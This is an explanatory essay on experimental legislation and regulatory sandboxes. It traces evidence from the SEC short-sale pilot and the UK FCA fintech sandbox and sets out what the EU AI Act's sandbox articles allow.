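# Experimental legislation and regulatory sandboxes for AI

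## What makes a law or a sandbox an experiment?

Experimental legislation consists of rules that apply for a limited time or to a limited group, so that a legislature or regulator can evaluate their effects before making a lasting decision. *Experimental Regulations for AI* (Ranchordas, 2021) traces the practice to seventeenth-century French legislation. Since 2003, the French constitution has expressly allowed legal experiments at both national and local level. The use of experimental legislation for AI is recent and mostly takes the form of regulatory sandboxes, in which selected firms test a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision.

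Governments turn to trials because a legislature that writes rules for AI has to guess what the systems will do, who will use them and which harms will matter, and it cannot easily change the rules afterwards. Ruschemeier (2025), in *Experimental regulation for AI governance with regulatory sandboxes*, starts from the premise that authorities and legislatures structurally lack knowledge about an emerging technology and its future. She does not think this problem is peculiar to AI, since environmental law and security law also rest on forecasts. Because of this lack of knowledge, she considers experimental regulation most valuable when it serves regulatory learning (what an authority or legislature finds out from a trial and can use to change rules or supervision) at least as much as it promotes innovation.

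### The terms, and what a valid trial needs

Such trials use several legal devices, and writers often use their names loosely. An experimentation clause lets an authority suspend or vary some of a law's requirements for a trial. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Neither is an experiment by itself. For example, a tax break that lapses after five years has a sunset clause, but it is an experiment only if someone has planned to measure its effects.

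A regulatory sandbox differs from both because it admits particular firms with particular products. The regulator may grant a participant a waiver, which is a decision not to apply a particular rule to that firm. The definition in *Experimental lawmaking in the EU* (Ranchordas, 2021) covers schemes that waive or modify requirements and schemes that only give tailored guidance, so a firm in a sandbox may have had good access to the regulator's staff without being excused from any part of the law.

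Ranchordas distinguishes two designs for experimental laws. In the first, a statute contains an experimentation clause, and a regulation made under it suspends some rules in part of the country. For example, five municipalities might follow the trial regulation while the rest keep the old rules. In the second, a higher level of government gives several lower ones the power to try their own solutions within a common framework. The first design gives a cleaner comparison because everyone in the trial group lives under the same rules. The second tests more ideas at once, but makes it harder to tell which difference between places produced which result.

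Her conditions for a sound experiment begin with a legal basis. Because a trial often sets existing law aside, a statute must state which provisions an authority may disapply, under what conditions and for how long. The remaining conditions concern method:

- The trial needs clear objectives, fixed in advance, against which someone can judge the results.
- It should apply to a representative sample.
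- It needs a time limit that suits its subject. Complaints about open discrimination by an AI system may arrive at once, while indirect discrimination may take far longer to show.
- Somebody must evaluate the trial, periodically or at the end, by objective criteria.

Governments often fail to meet even these seemingly modest requirements. Ranchordas reports that the French Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, reviewed the country's legal experiments in 2019. It found that some had unclear or even contradictory objectives and some had badly chosen samples, while the authorities had cut others short or extended them to everyone before any evaluation. She notes similar faults in the Netherlands, in Israel and in an EU trial of reduced value-added tax on labour-intensive services. The faults the Council found concern method, and a lawful trial can have all of them.

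### Measuring a rule against its absence

Evaluation is the hardest of these conditions to meet, because the effect of a rule is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and only the first can be observed. Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, wrote in a paper for the OECD on measuring regulatory performance that "regulation seeks to change behavior to produce desired outcomes" (quoted in Weiser 2017). If that is what regulation is for, counting inspections or satisfied firms does not measure its success. An evaluator has to know whether behaviour changed, whether the desired outcome followed, and whether both would have happened anyway.

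Evaluators usually compare participants with a comparison group of similar people or firms outside the trial, whose results show what would have happened without it. The comparison fails if the two groups differed at the start, because that difference, called a selection effect, can be mistaken for the effect of the trial. The standard protection is to assign participants by lot or by another procedure unrelated to their prospects.

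US agencies have some experience with this. In May 2019 the Penn Program on Regulation, the Administrative Conference of the United States (a federal body that advises agencies on procedure) and other partners held a workshop on "rigorous policy pilots". The reading list included *Learning What Works in Regulation*, an essay by Coglianese and Todd Rubin, and a report on regulatory experimentation that the law professor Zachary Gubler wrote for the Administrative Conference. In *How Federal Agencies Have Used Rigorous Policy Pilots to Learn*, published in The Regulatory Review the same year, the law professor Colleen Chien argued that such pilots are often feasible, lawful and worthwhile. In one of her examples, the US Patent and Trademark Office audited randomly chosen trademark registrations and documented how inaccurate the register was.

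Experimental rules are still rare. In *Experimental Rules*, Gubler (2014) looked for rules that end automatically and are expressly meant to generate data for a long-term decision. Over ten years, many agencies adopted such rules less than 1% of the time.

### The short-sale pilot

One of the rare cases is a careful experiment by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, on a rule about short selling. A short seller borrows a share, sells it, and hopes to buy it back at a lower price. From 1938 the rule allowed short sales of exchange-listed stocks only when the price had last moved up, a condition known as the tick test. It was meant to stop "bear raids", in which sellers drive a price down on purpose. By the early 2000s many people in the industry and in universities doubted that the rule was still useful, and the SEC decided to find out.

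In a financial regulation "pilot", regulators apply a proposed rule to a limited set of securities or institutions and use the results to decide whether to extend it to the whole market (Financial Economists Roundtable, 2020). In other fields, a pilot is usually a small study that shows whether a larger one is feasible.

The SEC's pilot under Regulation SHO lifted the price restrictions for a third of the companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US stocks. According to the SEC's *Economic Analysis of the Short Sale Price Restrictions* (2007), officials sorted the companies by the market that listed them, then by average daily trading volume in dollars, and within each market picked every third company, starting with the second. This worked much like a lottery, because a company's place in a sequence of three has no bearing on its prospects. The other two thirds kept the restrictions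 and served as the comparison group. SEC staff confirmed that the two groups were statistically similar before the trial began on May 2, 2005, and then compared them using data from before and during it.

The restrictions affected trading but little else. Short sales made up a smaller share of volume in the stocks that kept the restrictions, but the number of shares sold short and not yet bought back did not differ significantly between the groups. Staff found some evidence that the restrictions reduced price swings within the day, but no average effect on daily volatility. On the first day, exchange-listed stocks that kept the tick test outperformed exempt ones by about 0.24 percentage points, which suggests the test may have kept prices slightly too high. Without the stocks that kept the test as a comparison, no one could have separated that difference from the general movement of the market.

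The staff tested whether the rule prevented bear raids, its original target. If the restrictions stopped sellers from pushing prices below fair value, exempt stocks should show more sharp falls followed by recoveries, without a matching rise in sharp gains followed by falls. Over five-minute intervals, exempt stocks showed more reversals, but the increase was similar in both directions. Over thirty-minute intervals, the staff found no difference.

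The SEC had said at the outset that the data would help it decide whether to remove the price test for some or all securities, or to keep it and extend it to others. The SEC's *Amendments to Regulation SHO and Rule 10a-1* (2006) repeats these options. In June 2007 the commissioners voted to remove the test for all securities.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Uptick Rule* (2010) records that, before the vote, officials of the New York Stock Exchange had pointed out that no unusually rapid and large market fall had occurred during the pilot, so nobody had seen how stocks would behave in one without the tick test. Within months of the vote, markets became turbulent, and in September 2008, during the financial crisis, the SEC banned short selling in nearly 1,000 financial firms for two weeks. The SEC then reopened the question in *Amendments to Regulation SHO* (2009), citing extreme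 market conditions and weakened investor confidence. In February 2010 a divided Commission brought a restriction back. Under the final rule in the SEC's *Amendments to Regulation SHO* (2010), a circuit breaker restricts the price of short sales in a stock. By the Congressional Research Service's account, a fall of 10% in a day triggers the restriction, which lasts until the end of the next trading day.

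The crisis did not simply refute the pilot. The 2010 rule applies only to a stock in sharp decline, which is close to the condition that the pilot never observed. Critics, including two SEC commissioners, doubted that the agency had shown any harm from short selling even in such a decline. The pilot's sample was representative of stocks but not of market conditions, and no method of picking companies could have changed that.

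*Potential Pilot Problems* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2018) later found that the pilot also changed trading in the stocks that kept the rule. Those stocks therefore no longer reliably showed what would have happened without the trial, and a simple comparison between the two groups can misjudge the effect of changing the rule for everyone. Many academics also went on to credit the pilot with a wide range of indirect effects. *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment* (Black, Desai and colleagues, 2020) re-examined such claims and found little support for them, although the modest effects on trading held up.

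### Testing a rule and testing a product

In the short-sale pilot, the SEC tested a rule by changing it for some companies and comparing them with many similar companies still under the old rule. Most sandboxes instead test a product. A firm brings something new, the regulator watches it in use, and the law stays the same or is relaxed slightly for that firm alone. The UK's financial regulator ran the first well-known scheme of this kind, and the sandboxes in the EU AI Act mostly follow the same pattern.

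A trial of a product can show whether the product works, whether it harms its users, and how a firm might make it comply with the law. The regulator may also learn that a requirement is unclear or fits the technology badly. But a product trial can't show whether a requirement does more good than harm, because that takes a trial of the rule itself, comparing similar products with and without the requirement. If the regulator grants no waiver, products in the trial face the same requirements as those outside it, so no such comparison is possible.

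Some trials fall between the two. Chien's essay in The Regulatory Review discusses a US Food and Drug Administration pilot of a streamlined approval process for medical software. The pilot tested a regulatory framework, but only nine companies took part. Chien defends it as a set of case studies that the agency could use to refine the framework, which seems fair as long as nobody infers an average effect from nine firms. A regulator could also turn a sandbox into a test of a rule by accepting more eligible applicants than it needs, giving the waiver to some of them by lottery, and tracking the rest for comparison.

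Ranchordas treats sandboxes as a type of legal experiment but argues that they fall short of her standards for experiments. Her legal concern is that national authorities cannot excuse a firm from EU law unless EU law itself allows it, so a sandbox without a clear basis at EU level may leave participants unsure of their legal position. Writing in 2021 about the first draft of the AI Act, she asked for the final text to specify which kinds of relief it allowed.

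Her doubts about method are more fundamental, and several come from the legal scholar Saule Omarova. A regulator can supervise only a few tests. Its criteria may miss the risks a product would pose in the wider market, and a product that does well with a small, closely watched group may fail outside it. Admission rules make this worse by creating a selection effect by design, since a firm typically has to show that its idea is genuinely new and that it is fit to take part. Participants therefore differ from other firms from the start. Ranchordas asks that firms test AI systems on a representative sample of people, which a well-run sandbox could arrange, but it could hardly make the firms representative too without giving up the selection that defines it.

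The tests raise an ethical problem because they expose real people to an unproven system while the firm may face fewer constraints than usual. Ranchordas also distrusts the common argument for sandboxes, that law stifles innovation and firms need a space free of it. She thinks it distracts from the better reason to hold trials, which is to base legislation on evidence.

### Equal treatment, legal certainty and trials that never end

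An experiment deliberately treats like cases differently, which is an obvious problem for lawyers. Ranchordas recalls that in the 1980s and 1990s many of them thought experimental laws were contrary to basic principles. Ruschemeier restates the concern for AI, arguing that people must be able to foresee what the law requires of them and that the state may not make arbitrary exceptions or privilege particular actors.

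Miguel Poiares Maduro, then an Advocate General (an adviser to the judges) at the EU's Court of Justice, gave the main reply on equal treatment in his opinion in the *Arcelor Atlantique* case of 2008. He reasoned that a legislature can test a policy only by first applying it to some of those it might eventually cover, and that the difference in treatment is acceptable if it is temporary and follows objective criteria. On legal certainty, Ranchordas answers that the principle requires law to be clear and predictable, not unchanging. An obsolete statute may fail that standard, while a trial with definite boundaries and a known end date can meet it.

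Both replies work well for a trial like the SEC's, where picking every third company from a sorted list left no room for discretion. They are less convincing for a sandbox, where an official judges which applicants deserve a place, and a place may be worth money to a firm whose competitor did not get one. Published admission criteria help, but they still leave the official some discretion.

US courts have also questioned whether an agency has the power to run a trial at all. In 2018 the SEC adopted a pilot on the fees that stock exchanges charge, with 1,460 randomly selected stocks in its test groups. The exchanges sued, and in 2020 a federal appeals court struck the pilot down. In its opinion (published by FindLaw), the court stressed that the programme was "not a trial run of a new regulation" and only served to gather data for a possible later decision. Chien wrote in 2019, before this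 ruling, that the law does not stand in the way of pilots, and that view now needs qualifying.

The last worry is that trials become politically hard to end. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Why Policy Experiments Never End* (2026), Scott Wallsten, an economist who has advocated policy experiments, argues that firms invest and build their business around the new regime as soon as a trial starts, while usable data take years. By the time the data arrive, people are debating who would lose if the policy stopped rather than whether it worked.

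Wallsten's main case is a band of radio spectrum that the US communications regulator opened to shared use by the military and commercial firms. Commissioners called the scheme an experiment, and one said they could change it if the results were disappointing. In 2018 the regulator lengthened the licences and enlarged the areas they cover. Wallsten attributes these changes to bargaining among users rather than to evidence from the trial. More than a decade after the scheme began, people on different sides of the debate still disagreed about how to measure its success.

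Gubler argues that interest groups find temporary rules less valuable and that this helps explain why agencies adopt so few. This appears to contradict Wallsten, but the two claims are compatible because Gubler means rules that actually expire and exist to produce data, whereas Wallsten means programmes that politicians call experiments, often because a permanent version would not have passed.

Wallsten accepts that some trials end. The US patent office let one pilot programme lapse in 2024, after repeated extensions since 2013, and Texas closed a health-care trial in 2025 by moving its members to other coverage. He says such trials either never created a group strong enough to force renewal or came with a plan for the people who depended on them. He advises settling the rule for deciding, the terms of exit and who bears the burden of proof before anyone has a stake, but he doubts that governments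 can often make such promises binding. Sandboxes are partly protected from becoming permanent because each firm's test has its own end date. But the scheme as a whole usually has none, and the firms and officials who have built their work around it have the same reasons to defend it as the spectrum users had.

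## How did the UK fintech sandbox work, and what did it show?

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms and markets in the UK, announced its sandbox in November 2015 and began taking applications in 2016. The scheme was aimed at fintech, meaning financial products built on new technology. *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), the FCA's plan written for the Treasury, described a "safe space" where firms could try out products "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". It argued that uncertainty about the rules delayed new products and put off investors. Its figures came from other industries, where such uncertainty seemed to lengthen time to market by about a third and lower firms' value by about 15%.

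### How a test worked

Start-ups, established banks and the technology companies that supply them could apply. An applicant had to offer something for the financial industry that was genuinely new and had a good prospect of benefiting consumers. It also had to show that it needed the sandbox and had researched the rules and the risks. The FCA ran two rounds a year, each with a six-month test period, and gave every accepted firm a case officer who helped design the test.

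The FCA had four tools for getting a test started within the law:

- It could grant a restricted authorisation. New firms usually need the FCA's permission before they offer regulated financial services, and this gave them permission for the test alone, with requirements scaled to match.
- It could give individual guidance on how the rules applied to the test. A firm that followed the guidance could be sure that the FCA would not act against it.
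- It could grant a waiver from one of its own rules, if compliance would be unduly burdensome or would not serve the rule's purpose, and if the waiver did not harm the FCA's objectives. It could not waive requirements that came from EU law, which still bound the UK.
- It could promise in a letter not to take enforcement action over the test, provided it was reasonably satisfied that the test broke none of its requirements. The firm remained liable to its customers.

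Only the waiver let a firm do something a rule would otherwise forbid. In the first year, the FCA used restricted authorisation more than any other sandbox tool, so for many participants the sandbox was a supervised way to enter the ordinary regulatory regime.

To protect customers, the FCA considered letting firms test only on people who had given informed consent, as in a clinical trial. It saw that this could distort the results, because cautious people would decline and the rest would know about the test. It also considered making firms cover all losses, or giving customers the same rights as customers of any other authorised firm. In the end it chose to set protections case by case.

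The safeguards were often specific. Many firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies had to guarantee full refunds if funds went missing. Firms offering automated financial advice usually had a qualified adviser check the algorithm's recommendations. One sent customers their report at once but told them not to act on it until a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable. Another firm promised to sell a customer's house within 90 days or lend the customer 95% of its value interest-free, and the FCA made it hold extra capital in case the houses did not sell.

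Every firm also needed a plan for ending the test early with as little harm to customers as possible. After the test, the firm sent the FCA a final report, and once the FCA had reviewed it, the firm decided whether to launch. A firm with a restricted authorisation then had to ask the FCA to lift the restrictions.

### The FCA's assessment of its own scheme

The FCA assessed its own sandbox after the first year in the *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017). It had received 146 applications for the first two cohorts and accepted 50 firms, of which 41 had tested or were testing. The other nine never began testing, some because they could not secure the partners they needed.

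In the first cohort, 75% of accepted firms completed their tests, and about 90% of those were moving towards a wider launch. At least 40% of the firms that completed a test received investment during or after it. About a third of the firms that tested made significant changes to their business model before launch. The FCA saw these results as an early sign of success but thought it was too early to draw robust conclusions about competition.

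These figures have no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether an investment rate of 40% is high or low for young firms with a product nearly ready to sell.

Some individual tests produced better evidence. A large firm and a fintech company tested a savings product, and customers who used it saved at a significantly higher rate than a comparable control group. A firm that sent money to South Africa through a digital currency completed every transfer within an hour, at rates 5% to 50% cheaper than the best alternative.

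The FCA also learned that banks were refusing accounts to some sandbox firms, apparently without assessing them individually, which stopped some tests from going ahead as planned. It also found that start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance or run a trading venue often could not meet its entry requirements, even for a small test. This is useful regulatory learning, although a requirement that keeps small firms out is not necessarily too strict.

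### Did the sandbox help firms raise money?

Researchers have looked most closely at investment, which commercial databases record deal by deal. Their main difficulty is the selection effect, because the FCA picked firms for being new, useful and well prepared, and such firms might have attracted investment anyway.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 100 fintech firms apply. Fifty are strong and will each raise £3 million next year, and the other fifty are weak and will each raise £1 million, whether or not they are accepted. The regulator judges well but not perfectly, and accepts 40 strong firms and 10 weak ones. The accepted firms then raise £1.2 million more on average than the rejected firms (£2.6 million against £1.4 million), even though the sandbox had no effect on how much any firm raised.

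*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, by Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024), is the best-known attempt to get round this problem. The details here come from an earlier version, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), which describes the data and method at length. By spring 2019 the FCA had accepted 118 firms in five cohorts. The researchers found 106 of them in PitchBook, a database of investment deals. After dropping large firms and those with missing information, they followed the fundraising of the remaining 56 quarter by quarter from 2014 to mid-2019.

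Their main comparison was between firms that had already entered the sandbox and firms that would enter in a later cohort. For each firm, they measured how fundraising changed from its own earlier level. In the invented example, this would remove the false effect because the regulator chose both groups and each contains the same share of strong firms.

After entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15% more capital than firms still waiting to enter, or some $700,000 at the average deal size. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, an increase of about 50% on the average of 6.1%. A second comparison, with 158 similar firms that never entered the sandbox, gave almost the same results. In their 2024 article, Cornelli and colleagues also find significant positive effects on firms' survival and patenting.

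The 15% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. Most firms raise nothing in most quarters, so the paper uses the logarithm of one plus the amount raised. With so many zeros, the estimated percentage depends partly on whether amounts are in dollars or millions of dollars. The paper reports that other methods, which allow for the zeros, support the same conclusion.

Staggered entry accounts for differences between firms that the FCA accepts and firms that never get in, but it does not fully account for timing. Suppose, in the invented example, that firms apply just before they launch and that investors put in more money at launch. Accepted firms might then raise £2.6 million in the year they enter and £1 million in the year before. Firms in the sandbox would raise £1.6 million more than those still waiting, again even if the sandbox had no effect. This concern is realistic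 because the FCA required firms to be ready to test.

Cornelli and colleagues found no upward trend in fundraising before firms entered the sandbox, and a firm's cohort had little connection with its age or whether it was already earning revenue. These findings make it unlikely that the firms were already starting to raise more than other firms. But a firm that looks for money only once its product is ready would also show flat fundraising followed by a jump. The effect appeared in the first quarter after entry, peaked in the third and faded after about two years, a pattern that a single funding round at launch would also produce.

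Even if entry did cause the increase, the testing itself may have contributed little. Investors know little about a young firm, and they can infer from its acceptance that a regulator has examined it and thinks well of its idea. The paper describes this "stamp of approval" as a likely part of the explanation. The gains were larger for small and young firms, and after entry firms attracted more first-time investors and a larger share of foreign ones. Funding also rose slightly just before entry, when firms had not yet tested anything in the sandbox, perhaps because some had already told investors about their acceptance. In 2018, some participants told the consultancy Deloitte that their place was a "badge of honour".

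The case officers' advice probably helped too. Firms whose chief executive had a background in law gained less from entering the sandbox, perhaps because they needed the advice less. Relief from rules may have mattered least. *Regulation, information asymmetries and funding new ventures*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, links stricter state regulation of cryptocurrency in the US to more private investment, at least in states with a well-developed financial sector, which suggests that investors there valued the oversight.

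### Did other firms benefit?

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, are more doubtful about the benefit to participants. They matched each sandbox firm with a randomly chosen high-growth start-up from the same industry and founding year, giving 46 pairs for company accounts and 38 for fundraising. Sandbox firms had more employees than their counterparts and were more likely to raise money, but neither their size nor their fundraising changed significantly after entry. When they compared sandbox firms only with one another, they found weak signs of growth in staff and assets but no significant change in fundraising. They conclude that the FCA mostly picked better firms.

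This seems to contradict Cornelli and colleagues, but the estimates are rough. The margin of error for the chance of raising money in a quarter is about seven percentage points either way, so the data can't exclude a gain of three points. They do count against a 50% increase, which would be about ten points, since the sandbox firms in this sample raised money in about 20% of quarters before they entered. Hellmann and colleagues think part of the disagreement comes from how the two studies adjust for characteristics such as a firm's age.

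Their main finding is that more high-growth companies started in an industry after a firm from that industry entered the sandbox. They counted new high-growth companies, excluding sandbox firms, in 23 industries in each quarter from 2015 to 2020. Each additional entrant was associated with roughly 10% more new companies two quarters later and 6% more after three. In a similar analysis of 18 industries, about 4% more companies raised money four quarters after each additional entry. They found no such rise before entry, so it is less likely that sandbox firms simply came from industries that were already booming.

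Economists call such benefits positive externalities, and the authors suggest that they come from imitation. In their example, an equity crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes. Anyone starting another platform could then expect the FCA to accept the same arrangement.

The idea is plausible, but the evidence is fairly thin. Only three of the eight estimates, covering two outcomes in each of four later quarters, were significant even by a loose standard. The industry categories are also very broad. In one sample, about half of the sandbox firms were in general computing categories such as "computer programming activities". It is hard to believe that one fintech test led to a tenth more new companies across all of computer programming within six months. Some other change could have drawn both sandbox firms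 and their imitators into these industries, producing the same pattern.

### Allen's objections and Ringe's case for AI

In *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), the law professor Hilary Allen reviews ten years of fintech sandboxes. She finds evidence that they help the firms that take part, but very little about their effect on consumers or on regulation itself. She points out that Cornelli and colleagues caution in their 2024 article that their results "do not necessarily imply that sandboxes are unambiguously welfare-enhancing". They note that sandboxes often need public money, and that regulators have other aims besides helping young firms raise capital, such as consumer welfare and financial stability.

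Allen also doubts that regulators learn as much as they hope. Firms have no reason to join a sandbox if their products clearly comply with the law or if they think the law does not apply to them, so the regulator sees an unrepresentative group.

Her most serious worry is regulatory capture, in which a regulator puts the interests of the industry it oversees ahead of the public's. This can happen without bribery, because officials who get most of their information from firms may come to see the market as the firms do, especially when the technology is hard to understand. Allen thinks sandboxes make this worse, because officials who have chosen and helped a firm want it to succeed. They may become its "cheerleader" and be reluctant to share what they know with other regulators.

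This is mainly an argument from incentives, and Allen does not show that it happened at the FCA. Her closest example is from Canada, where the law professor Doug Sarro studied how securities regulators handled crypto trading platforms. The regulators kept using their sandbox tools to oversee the platforms long after the platforms had nominally left the sandbox. They tended to act on a risk only when it resembled a familiar one or had already seriously harmed consumers.

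Allen also thinks that regulators could learn much of this with fewer resources. She cites a 2019 report, written partly for the UN Secretary-General's special advocate on inclusive finance, in which almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would need. The report also found that regulators did not need a live test to resolve most of the questions that arose.

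Sandboxes have worked especially badly across borders. In 2019 the Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN), a group of financial regulators, ran a pilot in which eight firms tried to plan tests in several countries at once. According to JD Supra, none produced a plan that satisfied every jurisdiction. GFIN tried again in October 2020 with 23 regulators and received 38 applications. Each firm had to meet the criteria of every jurisdiction where it wanted to operate. Nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing. No further round had followed by the time of Allen's review.

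Wolf-Georg Ringe, a professor of law and finance at the University of Hamburg, is much more hopeful. He argued on the Oxford Law Blogs in 2023 that a sandbox suits AI because regulators can adjust it quickly, while legislation is slow to pass and hard to change. He said firms would get products to market sooner, regulators would find risks in a controlled setting, and both would learn from working together. He accepted that a good sandbox is expensive and that poor safeguards could undermine it, but thought the benefits of the technology far outweighed these drawbacks.

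Ringe wrote that sandboxes have been proven to shorten time to market. The FCA's evidence on this came largely from participants' own accounts. He also thought a sandbox would attract firms only if an experimentation clause let the regulator apply existing law flexibly. The FCA's first year suggests otherwise, since 146 firms applied to a scheme that mainly offered limited permissions and advice. Allen's complaint that sandboxes roll back legal protections also applies less to such a scheme than to one built on waivers.

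If the externalities that Hellmann and colleagues report are real, firms that the FCA never chose also benefited. That would answer part of Allen's objection and weaken her complaint that regulators pick winners. But the study measures new companies and investment, not prices or harm to customers, and imitators do no good if the product they copy is bad. The study also does not address her doubts about what regulators learn.

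Allen argues against AI sandboxes partly because generative AI may have little to offer the public. Her examples, such as a model that miscounted the letters in "strawberry", date from 2024 and early 2025, and they are now weak evidence because models have improved so much since then. Her points about unrepresentative participants and regulatory capture do not depend on these examples.

The FCA's safeguards should carry over to AI fairly well. Its tests of automated advice were already tests of algorithms under human review, and a hospital or an employer could test an AI system in the same way. The effect on funding may not carry over, because many AI products need no licence. Financial firms often need one before they can do business, so a limited licence and a regulator's good opinion are valuable to them and their investors.

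Compensation is also harder to arrange for AI. The FCA could insist on refunds or extra capital because customers stood to lose money, but someone whom an AI system wrongly screens out of a job may never find out. And a single AI product can fall under several regulators in one country, such as those for privacy, consumer protection and product safety, so even a domestic test may run into the trouble GFIN's applicants had across borders.

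## What do the EU AI Act's sandboxes allow?

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and mostly treats AI systems as products, with heavier duties for riskier uses. High-risk systems, such as those for recruitment or medical devices, face its strictest requirements short of a ban. Article 57 requires every member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox and sets out what participants can expect. Article 58 provides for common rules across the EU, and Article 59 covers the reuse of personal data.

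In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended Articles 57 and 58 of the AI Act and left Article 59 unchanged. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is an annotated copy of the Act that marks each change.

### From application to exit report

Suppose a start-up with fifteen employees has built a system that ranks job applications for employers but has not sold it yet. The Act classifies the system as high-risk because it is for recruitment. From 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned, the start-up must meet the Act's requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy before it can sell the system. It doesn't know, for example, how much human oversight a ranking needs if employers read only the top twenty applications.

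The start-up applies to its national sandbox, perhaps with an employer willing to try the system. *Article 58*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the selection criteria to be transparent and fair, and the authority must answer within three months. A small firm pays nothing, apart from exceptional costs that the authority may recover.

Article 58 obliges the European Commission to write these terms into an implementing regulation, a more detailed EU law that fills in the Act, so they are not quite promises to the start-up. The Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025) would have authorities consider whether a project is economically viable when they select participants. Under this criterion, an official could turn down an unproven start-up for having a weak business plan. In formal comments of March 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS),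 which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, pointed out that the AI Act contains no such criterion and that authorities may find it impossible to apply.

If the authority accepts the start-up, they agree on a sandbox plan, which sets out the aims, conditions, timetable and methods of the test. Under the plan, the system might first rank several thousand old applications, then rank new ones for three months alongside the employer's own recruiters. Since the 2026 amendments, the plan for any real-world test forms part of the sandbox plan, so the start-up does not have to prepare two documents.

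During the test, the authority advises the start-up on what the Act requires and looks for risks, especially to health, safety and fundamental rights. It might find that the system ranks people with career breaks lower, which would put many mothers at a disadvantage. The start-up would then have to reduce the risk. If it could not do so effectively, the authority could suspend or end the test, and would have to inform the AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps enforce the Act.

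At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the parties did, found and learned. The start-up can use it as evidence that the system complies. Market surveillance authorities, which check products on the market, must take the report "positively into account", and so must the independent bodies that certify some high-risk systems. Of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, only biometrics may require such a certificate. Our start-up would assess its own compliance, so the report would mainly help if an authority later questioned that assessment.

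An exit report is weaker evidence than conformity with a harmonised standard, a technical specification that creates a legal presumption of compliance. But only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updated that month. Until the others are published, an authority's view of what a requirement means in practice is very useful.

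The start-up could also test its system on real applicants without joining a sandbox. Article 60 allows this if the authority approves a testing plan. In countries whose law permits tacit approval, the plan counts as approved if the authority does not reply within 30 days. The test may last six months and can be extended once by another six. Applicants must give informed consent and can withdraw without disadvantage, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's output. The 2026 amendments opened this route to AI in many regulated products, including medical devices.

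A firm that already understands its obligations can probably start testing sooner under Article 60 than by waiting up to three months for a place in a sandbox. Sandboxes may therefore attract mostly firms with unresolved legal questions. Such firms are useful to an authority that wants to find unclear rules, but they will not be typical of the industry.

### Fines, liability and the missing waiver

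Authorities may not fine a participant for infringing the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection extends to other laws if the authority responsible for those laws took an active part in supervising the system and gave guidance on compliance. The start-up therefore has a good reason to want the data protection authority involved, since this can also protect it from fines under data protection law.

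The protection adds little at first, because the Act does not apply to testing before a system reaches the market unless the test takes place in real-world conditions. While the start-up's system only ranks old applications, there is little in the Act it could infringe. The protection becomes useful once the system handles live applications.

A participant also remains liable for any damage the test causes to others. If the system wrongly screens out an applicant who can prove a loss, the start-up may have to pay compensation even if it followed the authority's advice exactly.

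Continued liability could deter some applicants, particularly small firms that can't absorb a large claim. Such a firm would face the same liability for testing outside a sandbox, so the rule gives it no reason to avoid the sandbox in particular, though it may decide not to test on real people at all. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority had no shortage of sandbox applicants on similar terms, which suggests that the deterrent is not overwhelming. Relieving firms of liability would leave the injured person to bear the loss, or the taxpayer if the state stepped in.

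The only relief that Articles 57 to 59 give sandbox participants is protection from fines and, for some projects, permission to reuse personal data. Ranchordas had wanted the final text to specify what relief was available. The articles contain no experimentation clause that would let authorities waive the Act's requirements. Authorities may use whatever discretion the law already gives them to support innovation, and they keep all their powers to supervise and correct.

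The AI Act's sandboxes mostly provide supervised compliance. A start-up tries out a product, and the authority helps it meet rules that stay the same throughout. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, similarly describes official oversight that ensures compliance and reduces legal uncertainty. As in other product trials, an authority can learn that a requirement is unclear or needlessly expensive to meet, but not whether job applicants would be worse off without the requirement.

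The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the whole Act as "a space for perpetual experimentation and regulatory learning" and presents this as a source of instability. The Act has changed quickly, with major amendments two years after its adoption. But in the recitals of the amending regulation, lawmakers attribute the changes to late technical standards, delays in setting up national authorities and a heavier burden on firms than expected. They also cite consultations with stakeholders. They do not cite evidence from sandboxes, and few sandboxes existed that could have supplied any.

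### Reusing personal data

Article 59 comes closest to a real exception. Data protection law generally restricts the use of personal data for a purpose other than the one for which someone collected it. Article 59 allows such reuse inside a sandbox to develop, train and test an AI system, but only for a substantial public interest in one of five areas:

- public safety and public health, including the diagnosis and treatment of disease
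- the environment and climate change
- energy sustainability
- the safety and resilience of transport, critical infrastructure and networks
- the efficiency and quality of public administration and public services

A hospital that wants to train a tumour-detection system on old scans could qualify to do so in a sandbox. It would have to show that it needs the patients' data to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and that anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough. It would have to keep the data in a separate, protected environment with restricted access, watch for high risks to the patients' rights and be able to stop the processing. It could not share personal data created in the sandbox, and it would have to delete the data when its participation ended, or earlier if the retention period ran out. The authority would publish a short summary of the project.

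Under another condition, the processing must not lead to any measure or decision affecting the people whose data it uses. The hospital can therefore check whether the system would have spotted tumours on the old scans, but it can't rely on Article 59 to change those patients' treatment and see whether they do better. Police and prosecutors also need a specific EU or national law before they can reuse data in this way.

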